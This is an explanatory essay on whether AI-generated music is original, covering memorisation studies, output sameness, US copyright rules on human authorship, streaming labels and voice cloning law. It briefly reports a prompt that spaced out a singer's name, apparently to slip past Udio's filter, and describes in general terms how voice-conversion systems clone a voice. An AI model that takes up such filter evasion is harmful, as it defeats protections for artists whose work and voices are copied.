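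Results for YuE, another open song generator, seem to conflict. In *YuE* (2025), the developers gave the model 30 seconds of music and the original lyrics from each of 1,200 songs it had trained on, then compared its outputs with the training songs. Even the most similar pairs scored well below known cover versions for similarity, and the developers concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns "creatively". But Vohra and colleagues report that, also in 2025, a team led by Roh got YuE to replicate songs by entering their lyrics. Nonsense lyrics that sounded similar also worked, such as "Bob's confetti" in place of Eminem's "mom's spaghetti".

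Both results can be right. Comparing every output with every training song gives 1.44 million pairs, and the developers looked at the overall spread of the top 1%, or 14,400 pairs. A few dozen real copies could easily go unnoticed among that many. The developers had good evidence that YuE doesn't usually replay its training songs, but much weaker evidence that it never does.

The evidence on melodies alone is reassuring. *PopMelodyGen* compared 12,960 generated tunes with its licensed collection of real pop. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the tunes scored an average of 0.061 against their closest match in the collection, and the highest score was 0.336. A manual check of the top-scoring pairs found no obvious near-duplicates. But the paper compared the tunes only with that collection, so a generated melody could still match some other song by accident.

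### The 2024 examples

The best-known cases of copying come from the lawsuits that the major record labels filed against Suno and Udio in June 2024. The complaints included AI-generated songs that closely resembled famous recordings, and 404 Media published some of them with their prompts.

One prompt typed into Udio was "pop punk American alternative rock California 2004 rob cavallo". Cavallo co-produced Green Day's *American Idiot*, which came out in 2004. The result sounded very much like the album's title song and included its entire first verse, followed by a chorus of "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Another prompt was for holiday R&B by a Grammy-winning singer with a remarkable range, and included Mariah Carey's name with a space after every letter, presumably to get past a filter. 404 Media called the output a near-identical clone of "All I Want for Christmas Is You".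 The labels also said they got 29 outputs from Suno containing the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

The labels wrote these prompts to draw the songs out. In their complaint against Suno, they said they had used targeted prompts and specified the lyrics so that similarities in melody and rhythm would surface more easily. The words of a generated verse therefore prove nothing about the generator if somebody typed them in, and the quick brown fox suggests that this happened with Udio as well. The tune is more informative, because lyrics don't determine the notes.

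The labels used targeted prompts to show which recordings the companies had trained on. That is a sensible use of them, but they're a poor way to find out what an ordinary user gets. The examples show that the generators of 2024 could come very close to particular hits when given such prompts, and a Munich court has since found, in a judgment that isn't final, that two Suno models had memorised six compositions. Neither the examples nor the judgment shows how often the output comes that close to an existing song when a user types an ordinary request such as "sad song about my dog".

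### Where the argument fails

These findings count against the claim that a generator can only rearrange pieces of its training music. Generators sometimes reproduce pieces, but most of the outputs researchers have checked don't closely match any particular work, and nothing about how the systems operate suggests that they would. The A.V. Club's argument depends on every AI song being a copy, while the evidence only supports the claim that some are.

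The argument that AI music is unoriginal because each song copies everyone a little relies on two meanings of "copying". Every recording in the training data may have slightly changed the model's internal numbers, so all AI music may involve copying in the weak sense of being influenced by earlier recordings. But it doesn't follow that the music is unoriginal, as it would if "copying" had its ordinary meaning. A blues singer who has absorbed a thousand records has been influenced by all of them, and nobody thinks that this alone makes every song the singer writes a copy.

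Even if such a system can make original songs, musicians could still object that developers used their recordings without asking. That may be a serious wrong, but it concerns how the system was made. Every song could be new even if the developers had no permission to use the recordings, and a fully licensed generator could still produce copies.

A generated song can meet Jagger's condition if "original" means not copied from a particular work. But this isn't guaranteed, because someone who releases a generated song usually can't search the training data for a match.

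### New songs that all sound alike

A song can be thoroughly derivative without copying any other song. This is a better objection to AI-generated music than the A.V. Club's, and decent evidence supports it.

*MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) tested three open music generators on a very wide range of prompts, built in five ways, from blank prompts to sentences assembled from musical vocabulary. Each generator made 10,000 instrumental clips per method. The study then measured how much the clips differed from one another, with 0 meaning no difference. The average distance between two pieces was 0.61 for human-made music, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step was the newest of the three generators and followed its prompts best.

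The mix of keys and instruments hardly changed between a method that could produce only 64 different prompts and one that produced 10,000. All three systems overused common keys such as C and G major and relied heavily on piano, drums and bass guitar. Their tempos, though, varied about as much as those in human music, or more.

The headline figures come from CLAP, the program that Kim and colleagues found to respond mainly to the kind of sound, so they are better evidence that the clips sound alike than that the tunes are alike. The study also wrote its prompts by filling slots with random words, which people don't do, and it didn't include Suno or Udio, which may do better.

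Suno shows a similar pull towards the mainstream, at least in styles that are rarer online. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that its attempts at opera and at ghazal, a form of sung poetry from South Asia and the Middle East, were closer to real pop music than to real recordings of the genre requested. Mureka, a rival product, also drifted towards pop and rock in five of six regional genres. In a way, these systems failed to copy the genres well enough, and the resulting songs aren't fresh even though they don't replicate existing ones.

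*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) builds on the work of Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers and broke it down into value, novelty and surprise. Boden distinguished between what is new to its maker and what is new in history. She also described three ways of being creative: combining familiar things, exploring what a set of rules allows, and changing the rules.

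Generators can combine musical elements in new ways. Someone who asks for a sea shanty with a drum machine and a string quartet may well get one that nobody has heard before. Generators can also explore a style by producing another blues that fits the form. Changing the rules of music looks harder, since training rewards a model for predicting what existing recordings do. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because very few human songs change those rules either, and a rock song can be good without inventing a genre.

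Novelty also depends on who is listening. Rossignol and colleagues imagine a professional jazz musician who finds a generator's jazz unoriginal but is impressed by its hip-hop because they have heard much less hip-hop. If "original" means new to listeners, the same song can be original to one audience and not to another, and a person who knows little about a style will struggle to judge whether a song they generated in it is original.

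### Human musicians learn from records too

Defenders of AI music often point out that human musicians also learn by listening to other people's records, as the Rolling Stones did with American blues. If that doesn't make the Stones' songs copies, it is hard to see why learning from records should make a generator's songs copies.

This reply succeeds against the A.V. Club's argument. Vohra and colleagues give the example of three students learning from Bob Dylan. One might learn to write imaginatively in many genres, another might memorise every lyric on *Highway 61 Revisited*, and a third might pick up a bad impression of his voice and harmonica. All three have heard the same albums, so the albums can't be what makes one of them a copyist. People even copy without knowing it. In 1976 an American judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My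 Sweet Lord".

The common answer that generators are trained on far more music than any person could hear is true of only some of them. Qwen-Music's five million hours of audio would take about 570 years to play, but MusicGen's 20,000 hours are about what someone would hear by listening for two hours a day for 27 years, and Jagger has probably heard more than that. In any case, hearing more music ought to make a musician less dependent on any one source, and memorisation gets worse when the training set is small.

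A stronger answer is that songwriters draw on more than records. They also have their own lives and something they want to say, and a fair number of guitarists have arrived at something new because they couldn't play what they had heard. A generator has only recordings, descriptions and random draws. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace made an early version of this objection when she wrote that a computing machine couldn't originate anything and could only do what people told it to do. Random sampling partly answers her, since a generator regularly produces melodies that nobody specified, but dice can do the same without having ideas. If the ideas in a generated song have to come from somewhere, the obvious source is the person using the generator.

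The comparison with human learners also leaves out how many people use the same system. A songwriter who overuses G major and piano affects a few albums, but a popular generator that does the same can affect millions of songs by people who have never heard each other's work. Keating and colleagues point out that each of those people sees only the results of their own prompts, so they would find the sameness very hard to notice.

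## What counts as a person's own input

Jagger asked for "your own input and your own thoughts", but he didn't say how much input is enough or what kind he meant. Someone who types a sentence into a music generator and someone who spends a month writing, singing and editing with one can both say they made a song with AI.

### Five ways of working

Suppose a retired fisherman wants a song about selling his boat. The quickest way is to type "sad folk song about an old man selling his boat" into a music generator and keep whatever comes back. He has chosen the subject, mood and genre. The generator supplies the words, tune, chords, singer and arrangement, and would have done much the same for anyone who typed that line.

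He might be pickier. The first result has a banjo, so he adds "no banjo". Then the singer sounds about twenty, so he asks for an older voice. After forty attempts, he keeps a version in which the voice cracks on the last line. He didn't write the crack or ask for it, but he noticed that it suited the song.

If he writes the lyrics himself, listeners hear his sentences, including the name of the boat and the price he got for it. The lyrics also determine the number of lines and much of the rhythm, but the tune still comes from the generator.

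He can also supply the tune by uploading a recording of himself humming it or playing it on an accordion. Depending on the system and its settings, the result may keep the melody nearly note for note with new instruments, or keep little more than the tempo.

He gets the most control by working on separate parts. Some products can split a song into parts such as vocals, drums and bass, so he can rewrite the second verse, cut the introduction, or replace the guitar with his own playing. If he replaces everything but the drums, the music is AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.

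This order ranks input by how much the person decides, not by how hard they work or how good the song is. Writing forty versions of a prompt, for example, can take longer than writing a set of bad lyrics.

### Counting the bits

Counting the bits of information in a prompt gives a rough idea of how much the system has to fill in. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can usually guess the next letter from the ones before it. A 120-character prompt therefore holds about 120 bits.

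A codec can store music fairly well at 6,000 bits per second. At that rate, a three-minute song takes 1,080,000 bits (180 × 6,000), 9,000 times as many as the prompt. At MusicGen's 2,200 bits per second, it would take 3,300 times as many. Either way, nearly all the detail comes from the system, through its training and its random draws.

Choosing among results adds little to the total. Picking the best of 64 adds 6 bits, because six yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one item in 64. A 1,200-character page of lyrics holds ten times as much information as the prompt, but only about a thousandth as much as the recording.

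Bits don't measure creative worth, though. Hitting 120 keys at random would produce nearly 800 bits without expressing any thought. Most of the million bits in the song describe details such as exactly how a cymbal fades, while the riff of the Stones' "(I Can't Get No) Satisfaction" uses three different pitches and would fit in a short text message. Jagger's lyrics also account for only about a thousandth of the bits in a Stones record, but that doesn't mean he contributed almost nothing.

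A short prompt can't specify a song. Udio's own guide told users that "the same text describes an infinite number of possible audio tracks".

### Human authorship in American law

US copyright covers "original works of authorship", and American courts accept only humans as authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the agency's main guidance on the subject, traces this rule through older cases. In *Feist*, a 1991 dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court required a small amount of creativity and held that hard work alone was not enough. Of the three meanings of "original", "coming from the maker's own thought" is closest to this legal standard.

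Using a machine doesn't rule out authorship. A lithography company argued that Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde had no author because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1884, pointing to Sarony's choices of pose, costume, draperies and expression.

At the opposite extreme, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025. The Supreme Court turned down his appeal without comment on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

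According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the appeals court that ruled against him expressly left open how much human direction is enough for copyright. The Supreme Court could still take up the human authorship rule in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court declines to consider whether AI alone can create copyrighted* (2026).

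The U.S. Copyright Office gave the fullest official answer so far in January 2025. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control to make them authors of the result. As an example, it gave Google's Gemini a prompt describing a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also included a long list of instructions about light and focus. The picture left out some of the requested details. The system also filled in everything the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the next time.

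The Office didn't think revising a prompt helps. It compared this to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more results to choose from without gaining more control over how the system makes them. The comparison is a little unfair to someone who revises a prompt for a reason, such as to ask for no banjo, because that changes which results are likely as well as producing new ones.

Older disputes about commissioned work also influenced the Office. In one, a nonprofit conceived a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but the court held that this didn't make the nonprofit an author. In another, a client told a printer exactly how to compile some maps, and the client counted as the author because the printer only carried out the instructions. The Office considered prompting much more like the sculpture case.

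It was more generous about other kinds of input. It had registered a picture that an AI system made from the artist Kris Kashtanova's drawing of a mask and roses, but only for the parts of the drawing that viewers could still see. It had also accepted a comic book with AI-generated images, for the human-written text and the way the author had selected and arranged the material. Most of its examples are visual, but the same principles give roughly these results for music:

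| Way of working | What US copyright probably covers |
|---|---|
| One-line prompt | Nothing in the song |
| Repeated prompting and picking one result | Nothing in the song |
| Writing the lyrics | The lyrics |
| Uploading a melody or performance | Whatever listeners can still hear of it |
| Editing and replaying parts | The new parts, and the edits or arrangement if they are creative enough |

The Office generally won't register a selection or arrangement of only two or three elements, so joining two generated verses to a generated chorus may not qualify.

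A song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. If the fisherman writes the words and tune and uses a generator to perform them, he should own the song but may own little of the recording. He can still sell the recording, but he can't stop anyone from copying the generated guitar part.

By May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) had registered more than a thousand works whose makers disclosed the AI-generated parts and gave up any claim to them. The office described "Where That Came From", by the country singer Randy Travis, as a good example of AI assisting a person. Health problems have limited Travis's speech, and the recording uses an AI clone of his voice.

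### Where the line might move

Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to overrule the Copyright Office's position on prompting. IP & Media Law Updates reports that he used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, then refined it in Photoshop. He argues that the Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when their pictures depend partly on luck. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* describes his claim that the prompts were deliberate steps toward an image he already had in mind.

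The government disagrees. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026) argues that Allen chose his favourite from an array of machine-made images and "modestly revised" it. Allen could have registered his Photoshop work if he had given up any claim to the rest of the image, but he refused.

Both sides finished their written arguments early in 2026, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The law firm Romano Law says the case affects musicians, among others. A win for Allen could help the fisherman who made forty attempts, though it might only force the Office to look more closely at each application.

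Ankit Sahni's case is closer to that of a musician who uploads a melody. Sahni photographed a sunset and had an AI system redo the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result because Sahni had too little control over it and the original photograph wasn't clearly visible in it. Sahni sued in May 2026. The Office could raise the same objection to a song if the musician's uploaded tune is no longer easy to recognize in it.

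In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted an argument like Allen's when it ruled that copyright protected an image a man had made with the generator Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts and a series of adjustments. The court started from the same rule, that an author must be human, but it treated his choices and corrections as personal expression. The US Copyright Office considers who controls how an idea becomes a finished work, so even 600 prompts may not be enough. The Beijing ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

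### Registration, charts and labels

Songwriters have to register their songs with a collecting society to get paid when radio stations, venues and streaming services play them. In October 2025 the two largest American societies, ASCAP and BMI, announced that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not fully AI-generated ones. Someone who wrote the lyrics and generated the rest with AI could apparently register the song, while someone who only typed prompts could not.

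Sweden's official chart has a stricter rule. In January 2026 the industry body behind it excluded a hit by an artist called Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated. The song's makers protested that experienced songwriters had put a lot of time and care into it and had used AI as a tool. So a song might have enough human input to earn royalties from a collecting society but still be excluded from a chart. Billboard was more permissive, at least in November 2025, when "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust topped its country digital sales chart.

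Much of the public would side with the Swedes. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Among those who stream music, 60% thought fully AI-generated tracks shouldn't appear alongside human-made ones in major charts. Of all respondents, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement, and 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks.

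The survey also found that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In France, slightly more people wanted labels on AI-assisted music (90%) than on fully AI-generated music (88%). People evidently want to know about some uses of AI they don't mind. But if every track that involved any AI were labelled, many records would soon carry the label, and listeners would learn little from it about who wrote the song.

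Deezer labels only music that it considers fully AI-generated. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that the company had tagged more than 14 million albums since June 2025. Deezer also keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and in October 2026 it promised to add a switch by the end of the year that would let users remove them from search results.

Deezer's detector detects traces that generators leave in the sound, so it can't show who wrote the words or the tune. If the fisherman writes both and has a generator perform them, his song may well get the same label as one that someone generated by typing a single line. A song written by a chatbot and then recorded by a person with a real guitar would probably get no label.

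Credits could be more precise. In September 2025 Spotify backed an industry standard for stating separately whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. The standard works only if musicians fill in the credits honestly.

### Uploads and listeners

Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of all tracks delivered to it. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July, Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) put the share at half. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of deliveries on peak days.

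Few people play these tracks. Wendel reported that they account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In a typical fraud, someone uploads thousands of tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still about 85%, genuine listening to these tracks makes up less than half a percent of all streams, partly because Deezer doesn't recommend them. Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its figures suggest that most uploads don't come from hobbyists trying to express something.

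Deezer's best-known statistic comes from its first survey, in November 2025, which reported that 97% of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music (Deezer, 2025). Participants heard two AI-generated songs and one real one, and presumably passed only if they sorted all three correctly. If so, someone who tossed a coin for each song would fail seven times in eight, or 87.5% of the time.

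The actual pass rate of 3% is well below that, perhaps because people assume most music is made by humans. If listeners heard no difference and called any song human 80% of the time, 3.2% would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The result fits the view that most people can't hear the difference, but "97%" makes it sound more dramatic than it is.

Deezer's 2026 figures support the same conclusion. Wendel reported that 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one. These were different groups, but if they were alike, at least 31% of users would have such tracks in their playlists without realising it. Listeners who can't tell whether a song is AI-generated are unlikely to be able to tell how much the person using the generator contributed.

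### Choosing and ordering

Some defenders of prompting argue that choosing is itself creative work. One group of publishers told the U.S. Copyright Office that a person who keeps prompting until the result matches what they want is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. Photographers also throw away most of their pictures, and record producers pick among takes. An American court suggested in 1951 that an engraver whose hand jumped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accident and own the result.

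Universal Music Group said that someone who prompts an AI system for a song is no more its author than someone who asks a musician friend to "write me a pretty love song in a major key". Universal has a commercial interest in this view because it sells recordings that compete with generated ones. The law professor Daniel Gervais similarly argued that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds the right painting in a gallery doesn't become its painter. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Gans described asking an AI system for a picture of a copyright official opening a can of worms and admitted, "I didn't know what was going to come out."

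The comparison with a painter works best when each attempt builds on the last. A painter keeps working on the same canvas, but a new prompt often produces a whole new song, so the fisherman who prompts again to remove the banjo may lose the cracked voice as well. Tools that regenerate one passage and leave the rest alone make the work much more like painting. The Copyright Office accepted that such tools can give users real control over individual elements.

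The gallery comparison fits the one-line prompt better than the forty attempts, because a gallery visitor can't ask for changes to the work. Someone who commissions a song can, but people still credit the songwriter. A producer who picks the best of forty takes is credited as a producer, not as a singer. Choosing can therefore be creative work without being the same work as writing or performing. Jagger asked for input and thoughts, which is less than legal authorship requires, so someone who chooses carefully among AI-generated songs might satisfy him and still be refused registration by the Copyright Office.

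One way to check whether a person's choices mattered is to compare their result with what other people would have made. Suppose ten people start from the same prompt and refine it to their own taste. If their songs differ no more than ten random results would, their choices made little difference. Keating and colleagues found that much more varied prompts hardly changed the mix of keys and instruments, which suggests that this could easily happen with some generators. The fisherman's lyrics would easily pass this test, because nobody else would have put in the name of his boat.

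## Copying a singer's voice

Suppose the fisherman writes and sings his song about the boat himself, then uses software to make the vocal sound like Mick Jagger. Jagger would still object, even though the fisherman contributed a great deal to the song. Jagger's first complaint to Billboard was about AI imitating him "vocally", which applies however hard the imitator worked.

### How voice conversion works

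Voice conversion changes who seems to be singing but keeps most of the performance. This is possible because two people can sing the same note and still sound different. Any singer who holds the A below middle C produces a tone at 220 vibrations a second and overtones at 440, 660, 880 and so on. The strength of each overtone depends largely on the shape of the singer's throat and mouth, and the pattern of strengths accounts for much of the voice's timbre, or characteristic sound.

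A conversion system splits a vocal into the speech sounds and their timing, the pitch, the loudness and the singer's timbre. Pitch and loudness are fairly easy to measure. The speech sounds are harder, because vowels and timbre are both patterns of overtone strength, so the same part of the sound carries both the "ah" and the singer's identity. To separate them, *Everyone-Can-Sing* (2025) uses an encoder adapted from a speech recognition model. Such a model has to treat a soprano's "ah" and a baritone's "ah" as the same sound, so it learns to ignore the difference between them.

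Developers don't need recordings of two people singing the same song. During training, the system takes a vocal apart and tries to rebuild it:

rebuilt vocal = decoder(speech sounds, pitch, loudness, the singer's own timbre)

To convert a voice, the user changes only the last item:

converted vocal = decoder(speech sounds, pitch, loudness, another singer's timbre)

If traces of the first singer remain in the numbers that represent the speech sounds, the resulting voice is a blend of the two singers. Copying a voice this way is similar in principle to the face replacement in "In the Stars", where a double's expressions controlled a young Jagger's face.

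The system may also have to move the tune into the new singer's range. Raising a melody by n semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(n/12), so raising a man's note by twelve semitones, or one octave, doubles its frequency from 150 to 300 vibrations a second.

The software mostly keeps the timing, slides and vibrato of the singer whose recording it converts, along with much of the accent. A convincing fake Jagger therefore needs a singer who can already imitate his drawl and the way he pushes against the beat. Otherwise, the software puts Jagger's timbre on someone else's performance, which might fool a listener for a line or two.

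### Why a short recording can be enough

Older methods adjusted a whole model to one person. The makers of RVC, a free program popular with hobbyists, recommend at least ten minutes of clean recordings for this. Newer "zero-shot" systems need no further training for each new voice. *HQ-SVC* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts singing to a voice it was not trained on. The system in *Everyone-Can-Sing* needs only a sample of the person speaking, such as a clip from an interview.

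A short sample is enough because the model has already learned from many other people's voices how, for example, an "ah" changes as the pitch rises and what a breath sounds like before a loud note. The system uses the sample only to place the new voice among all the voices the model can produce, and it typically records that position as a few hundred numbers.

A minute of Jagger chatting doesn't show how his voice roughens when he shouts, so the model has to estimate that from other singers. A short sample also misses how his voice changed between 1965 and 2026. *YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing zero-shot systems often fail on real songs because harmony vocals interfere and the software misreads the pitch. On a Stones chorus where Richards sings above or below Jagger, a pitch tracker might jump from one man's voice to the other's. The paper reported better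 results with a system built for such conditions, so these problems are unlikely to protect singers for long.

### The dispute over "I Run"

The best-known recent argument over a copied voice concerns "I Run", a dance track by the English producer Harrison Walker, who records as Haven, and Jacob Donaghue, known as Waypoint. They deny copying anyone. The song spread on TikTok in October 2025. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* reported more than 1.95 billion views across about 503,000 videos. The song reached number 11 on Spotify's American chart, according to CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026).

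Many listeners thought the uncredited singer was Jorja Smith, a British R&B singer. The producers said Walker had recorded the vocal himself and they had used Suno to give it a female tone. According to Music Business Worldwide, the producers had asked for "soulful vocal samples" and said they hadn't mentioned Smith.

NME reported that streaming services took the song down over alleged copyright infringement and impersonation just as it seemed about to enter the British and American charts. It reappeared, and the services removed it again. Smith's label, FAMM, accused Haven's team of using four distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services, to get around the takedowns. FAMM also said that Haven's representatives had asked Smith to sing on a remix after the song went viral, and that the label ignored the request.

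The producers then rereleased the song with a new vocal. Particle.news' *Jorja Smith's Label Seeks Royalties Over Viral 'I Run'* named the singer as Kaitlin Aragon and reported that Spotify had paid no royalties on the original.

The new vocal didn't end the dispute. By early December 2025 FAMM was seeking a share of the royalties, and its claim seems to depend on how the song was written as well as how it sounded. According to Complete Music Update, the label wanted to know whether AI had also generated the melody and lyrics and, if so, whether the system had learned from Smith's music. In that case, it would seek part of the song's copyright and divide the money with her co-writers. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) went further, reporting that FAMM believed AI trained on Smith's catalogue had written the words and tune. Walker said he had used AI only on the vocals. Unlike an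 objection to the voice alone, a share of the song's copyright would also cover Aragon's version.

CMS still described the claim as ongoing in January 2026, and it seems not to have been settled or decided by a court since.

The producers' account could be true even if the vocal sounded a lot like Smith. In ordinary voice conversion, someone has to supply a sample of the target's voice. But a Suno prompt for a soulful female voice might produce one close to a well-known soulful singer's without anyone naming her. Smith's recordings may have influenced the result, but outsiders can't check because Suno is secretive about its training.

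Comparing the original vocal with Smith's voice and those of fifty other British soul singers would help show whether the likeness is a coincidence. If the vocal were much closer to Smith's voice than to anyone else's, coincidence would be harder to believe. If it were about equally close to a dozen of the singers, listeners may have heard a type of voice and named the most famous singer who has it.

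FAMM's better complaint, which can be judged without knowing how Suno works, is that Haven and its labels didn't clear up the confusion once people started guessing. MusicRadar quoted FAMM as saying that they could have told the public Smith wasn't on the record but "appeared to revel in the confusion".

"I Run" is hard to judge by Jagger's standards. If Walker told the truth, he wrote and sang the song, so he contributed more than most users of music generators do, but he may still have released a record that sounded like somebody else.

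### Fake releases under real artists' names

Other fakes rely on an artist's name more than on the voice. Distributors send each recording to a streaming service with an artist's name, and the service adds it to that artist's page, usually without asking the artist. Anyone who can get a file past a distributor can therefore put a fake album on another artist's page.

In July 2025, a fan congratulated the English folk singer Emily Portman on *Orca*, an album she had never heard of. It was probably AI-generated and had appeared on her pages on several streaming services. In the same month, 404 Media reported that a new song had appeared on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a Texas songwriter who was shot dead in 1989. The man who runs Foley's label said it sounded nothing like Foley. The poor likeness hardly matters to a fraudster, because the page's followers will play the song before they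 notice.

Jagger's objection covers fakes of this kind only if they also sound like the band. He didn't name any clone of his own voice in the published answer, and there is no good source for a commercial release that used one. Hobbyists have very likely made some, but that is a guess based on how many other famous singers they have cloned.

In September 2025, Spotify tightened its rules to allow vocal impersonation, with or without AI, only when the impersonated artist has agreed to it. It also promised to deal faster with music delivered to the wrong artist's page and to let artists report it before release. YouTube lets people request the removal of realistic AI-generated material that looks or sounds like them, and it considers whether the material is parody or satire before deciding. Record companies have a separate process for requesting the removal of material that copies their artists'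 singing or rapping voices.

These rules work much faster than a lawsuit, but they depend on a complaint and on the company's opinion of what counts as impersonation. Spotify removed "I Run" and withheld the money before any court considered whether the vocal was Smith's in any sense. That suited Smith, but a singer whose natural voice resembled hers would have had good reason to worry about the same procedure.

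### Human sound-alikes in court

American courts dealt with copied voices long before AI. In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Although the agency had permission to use the song, a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that a company wrongs a professional singer under California law if it deliberately imitates her distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

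Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992. He had publicly refused to do commercials, but the snack company Frito-Lay advertised Doritos with a jingle modelled on his "Step Right Up", sung by a man who had spent years perfecting a Waits impression. The same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. It said the law protected Waits's voice but not his style of singing.

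Jagger would easily meet the tests for a famous and distinctive voice. But both cases concerned advertisements, and a song like "I Run" doesn't advertise another product. American copyright law also expressly allows people to imitate a recording as long as they create the sounds themselves, which is why tribute albums are legal. A cloned voice on an otherwise new song could be covered by neither rule.

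### Tennessee and the NO FAKES bill

Tennessee tried to close that gap with the ELVIS Act, which its governor signed in March 2024. The act protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and its definition of a voice includes simulations. It also makes it unlawful to supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Byte Back (2026) counted eight states with laws on AI replicas, though some of those laws mainly cover performers or the dead.

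Congress is considering the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give every individual the right to decide who may use their voice or visual likeness in a "digital replica". The bill defines this as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The bill doesn't mention citizenship, so Jagger would apparently have the right too.

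The bill fits his complaint quite closely, because both are about releasing a replica and not about making one in private. Jagger had also objected to AI that imitates the band "instrumentally", but the bill doesn't protect guitar playing, so an exact copy of Richards's sound without vocals would be legal under it.

Under the bill, owning a recording wouldn't include the right to clone the singer's voice, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The American company ABKCO owns most of the Stones' 1960s recordings. It could authorise a remix of "Satisfaction", but it couldn't license a new song in Jagger's voice unless he had given it that right.

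Under the bill, someone who releases a replica is liable only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. Had the bill been law in the United States in 2025, Smith would first have had to show that people could readily identify the vocal on "I Run" as hers. The producers could then have replied that they had never asked for her voice, but each complaint they received would have weakened that defence. The bill protects people who take a replica down promptly once they know about it, and FAMM accused Haven's team of doing the opposite.

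A company would be liable for a product that it designed or advertised mainly to copy specific people without their permission, such as a downloadable "Mick Jagger voice", but usually not for a general-purpose music generator that somebody else misuses. Streaming services would have to remove a replica after a valid notice. Those that mostly host users' uploads would also have to block later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint. A fingerprint identifies one particular recording, so a new song generated in the same voice would need a new notice.

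The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill doesn't appear to have passed by early December.

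In the meantime, some singers are trying to protect their voices with trademarks. The law firm CLL reported that Lionel Richie applied in June 2026 to register short clips of himself singing famous lines, including "Hello, is it me you're looking for?" A trademark in that clip might help him against an advertiser who cloned it, but it would be much less useful against a clone of his voice singing new words.

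### Britain and Denmark

Jagger, Smith and the makers of "I Run" are all British, and the UK has no specific right in a voice. Performers there control recordings of their performances, but not imitations. Their best hope is usually a claim for passing off, which applies when someone misleads the public into thinking a product comes from the claimant or has the claimant's approval. Rihanna won such a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it. FAMM's complaints about public confusion would matter in a passing-off claim. A claim over a song openly labelled "AI Jagger" might fail, because the song would mislead hardly anyone. The government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether Britain needed a new personality right.

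Denmark's government has gone further, sending the EU a draft law that would forbid people to publish realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. The draft would also protect performers against realistic digital reproductions of their performances, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. That might cover instrumental playing, which the American bill does not. Protection under the draft would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and people could report imitations to online platforms as illegal content under existing EU rules.

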